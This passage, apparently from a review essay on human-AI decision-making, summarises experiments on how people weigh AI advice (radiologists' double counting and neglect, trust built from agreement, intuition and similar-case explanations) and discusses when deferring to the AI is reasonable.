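with much the same w on every case. If they had instead lowered w whenever they knew something important that the algorithm didn't, that would have counted against this explanation.

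A person may know that a case is different and still give the model's estimate the usual weight, which would keep them from acting on the cue. The buyer in the section on theory should lower the weight on the model's price from 0.8 to about 0.3 for unusual flats, which would leave a typical error of about $166,000. If the buyer keeps the weight at 0.8, the typical error is about $243,000, which is worse than the $200,000 from ignoring the model.

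In the warning experiments, people who adjust naively take similar amounts off every prediction, whereas with constant weighting the correction grows with the gap between the person's estimate and the model's. Someone who always gives the model's price a weight of 0.6 ends up $40,000 from that price when the two estimates are $100,000 apart, and $240,000 from it when they are $600,000 apart. A researcher who looked only at the distance from the model's price might conclude that this person had become suspicious of the second flat, although they used the same method both times.

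The forecasting experiment tested a closely related problem, though not unusual inputs directly. A model that lacks an important fact about a product is much like one that can't account for an extra bathroom. Sensible deference doesn't explain the results well, because telling people which facts the algorithm used reduced their errors. They evidently had useful information that they hadn't been using well.

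### Errors in combining one's own evidence with the AI's

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how professional radiologists work out what an AI's assessment adds to their own reading of the same image. On average, AI predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate, but information the AI lacked did.

Moehring gives more detail in an interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025). More than 225 radiologists took part, and the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them. The radiologists' assessments moved towards the AI's. They became more accurate when the AI was confident, especially that a patient did *not* have a condition, but did worse than without it when it was uncertain.

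The researchers identified two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which the researchers call *AI neglect*. Radiologists also treated the AI's assessment of an X-ray as independent of their own, which is the double counting described in the section on theory.

The second error can make an uncertain prediction harmful. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that makes the disease nine times as likely, which brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI also reports 50%, based only on the same shadow, so the right answer is still 50%. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence will multiply the odds by nine again and conclude that the chance is 90%. Giving the AI's evidence half weight would reduce this to 75%, so in this case neglect partly corrects the double counting.

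A radiologist who makes these errors knows that 50% means the AI is unsure, but misjudges what that implies for the patient. An extra prediction could make an ideal reasoner less accurate only if it also led them to put in less effort. The drop in accuracy from uncertain predictions is therefore evidence against purely rational deference. If accuracy had not dropped, that would have been evidence against faulty reasoning as the explanation.

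The experiment varied the information radiologists had, not how unusual the X-rays were. On average, these radiologists followed the AI too little, so only warning them to trust it less would have made the problem worse.

Different groups can respond too weakly to confident AI predictions for different reasons. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that participants in their fact-checking study did so mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own evidence, whereas the radiologists judged their own evidence about right and underestimated the AI. Information about the AI could correct the radiologists' mistake, but the fact-checkers would need to learn how often they themselves were wrong.

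### Judging the AI by whether it agrees

People who receive no feedback on an AI's accuracy still form an opinion of it. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether they do so by comparing its answers with those they already feel sure of. If so, people would come to trust an AI on familiar cases and keep trusting it on cases where they have no idea of the answer. That would interfere with their understanding of a warning about one strange case, because they would weigh it against a long record of apparent success.

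In the first of three experiments, 301 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. They began with 20 questions that most people answer confidently, though not always correctly. The AI's predictions matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these questions, depending on the group, but were correct on 70% in every group. Everyone then saw the same ten predictions on questions that people tend to be unsure about.

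If the AI had agreed with people more often before, they followed both its right and its wrong predictions more on these ten questions. They also thought it was more accurate, although its accuracy had been the same in every group.

On the first 20 questions, the AI that agreed 100% of the time made all six of the majority's mistakes. The AI that agreed 40% of the time answered those six questions correctly, so people could have learned much more from it, but they relied on it less.

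Lu and Yin found a limit to this explanation in a second experiment, with 466 people. Before the last ten questions, they told participants that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of the earlier ones. Participants who were told 80% followed the AI more, and earlier agreement no longer made a significant difference. Relying on earlier agreement therefore seems to matter mostly when people have no accuracy figures. It can't easily explain behaviour in the experiments on flat prices, where participants had seen real prices during practice.

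The third experiment, with 402 people, varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the AI. Disagreeing with the AI on questions they felt sure of made people rely on it less, but only if they had also agreed with it on other questions they felt sure of. This result is less certain than the others because the analysis left out almost a quarter of the participants to keep the groups comparable.

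Using agreement as a guide is reasonable if a person's confident answers are usually right, because an AI that contradicts them is then probably often wrong. The method fails when people are confidently mistaken, or when the AI's record on familiar cases doesn't carry over to strange ones. Lu and Yin tested only the first failure. Their last ten questions were hard for people, but the AI was as accurate on them as on the earlier ones.

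### No intuition strong enough to override the AI

A person who doubts the AI still needs some idea of the right answer. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to think aloud as they used an AI to guess incomes or to match biographies with professions. Each person judged 16 cases alone, then again with the AI's prediction and an explanation. The AI was wrong on six of the 16.

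The researchers found that people overrode the AI when they had a strong feeling about the answer, disagreed with something in the explanation, or saw a sign that the prediction was unreliable. Those with only a weak feeling tended to look for a flaw in the explanation and accept the prediction if they found none. Some participants correctly said, without being warned, that an AI might do badly on rare cases, such as a biography in an uncommon format.

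One kind of explanation worked much like a warning. It showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The table counts every time the AI was wrong and people saw these examples, combining the published figures for the two tasks.

| AI's predictions on the two similar cases | Occasions | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33 | 27% |
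| One right, one wrong | 22 | 23% |
| Both wrong | 23 | 87% |

Seeing two similar cases that the AI had gotten wrong persuaded people to override it, often even when they had first made the same mistake themselves. The examples showed the true answers, so they gave people both a reason to doubt the prediction and a possible replacement, while an ordinary warning gives only a reason to doubt. This fits the idea that many people follow advice despite a warning because they lack a usable alternative.

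These results may overstate how well the method works. In this study, two wrong examples never appeared next to a right prediction, so the signal produced no false alarms. A single wrong example, which did appear next to right predictions, had no visible benefit. A truly unusual input may also have no similar cases in the training data, and the nearest ones could then be misleading.

Chen and colleagues also did not vary the strength of people's intuitions, so the link between weak intuition and deference is only a correlation. To test whether weak intuition causes deference, researchers could give some participants enough practice to form strong intuitions. If those people followed wrong advice as often as before, that would be evidence against the explanation.

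### When following the advice is reasonable

When people's intuition is weak, sensible deference also explains more of why they follow the AI. Someone who has no idea what a biography's author does for a living should probably accept the AI's guess. Much of what these experiments count as overreliance may be equally sensible. The table compares people's accuracy with what they would have achieved by always following the AI.

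| Task | People alone | People with AI | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an ingredient, suggestion shown immediately | 42% | 56% | 75% |
| Choosing an ingredient, after a delay | 42% | 57% | 75% |
| Recruiting, 75% AI | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| Recruiting, 85% AI | 72% | 74% | 85% |
| Guessing incomes, similar cases shown | 61% | 71% | 62.5% |
| Matching biographies, similar cases shown | 60% | 71% | 62.5% |

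Only the people who saw similar cases did clearly better than the AI. The recruiters with the 85% AI, who supposedly relied on it too much, would have done 11 points better by following its advice. They overrode it on about a quarter of the applications, often when it was right.

As one would expect from reasonable people, recruiters followed the better AI more, and Lu and Yin's participants adjusted to an AI's stated accuracy. But sensible deference can't explain why seeing a red triangle earlier made it more persuasive, or why an uncertain prediction made radiologists less accurate than no prediction.

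The remedy depends on why people follow the AI despite a warning. If they have nothing better to go on, a stronger warning will either fail or push them towards worse answers, and they need another test or a colleague's opinion instead. If they could work out a good answer but don't stop to do so, making them commit to an answer before they see the advice may help more than a warning beside the advice.
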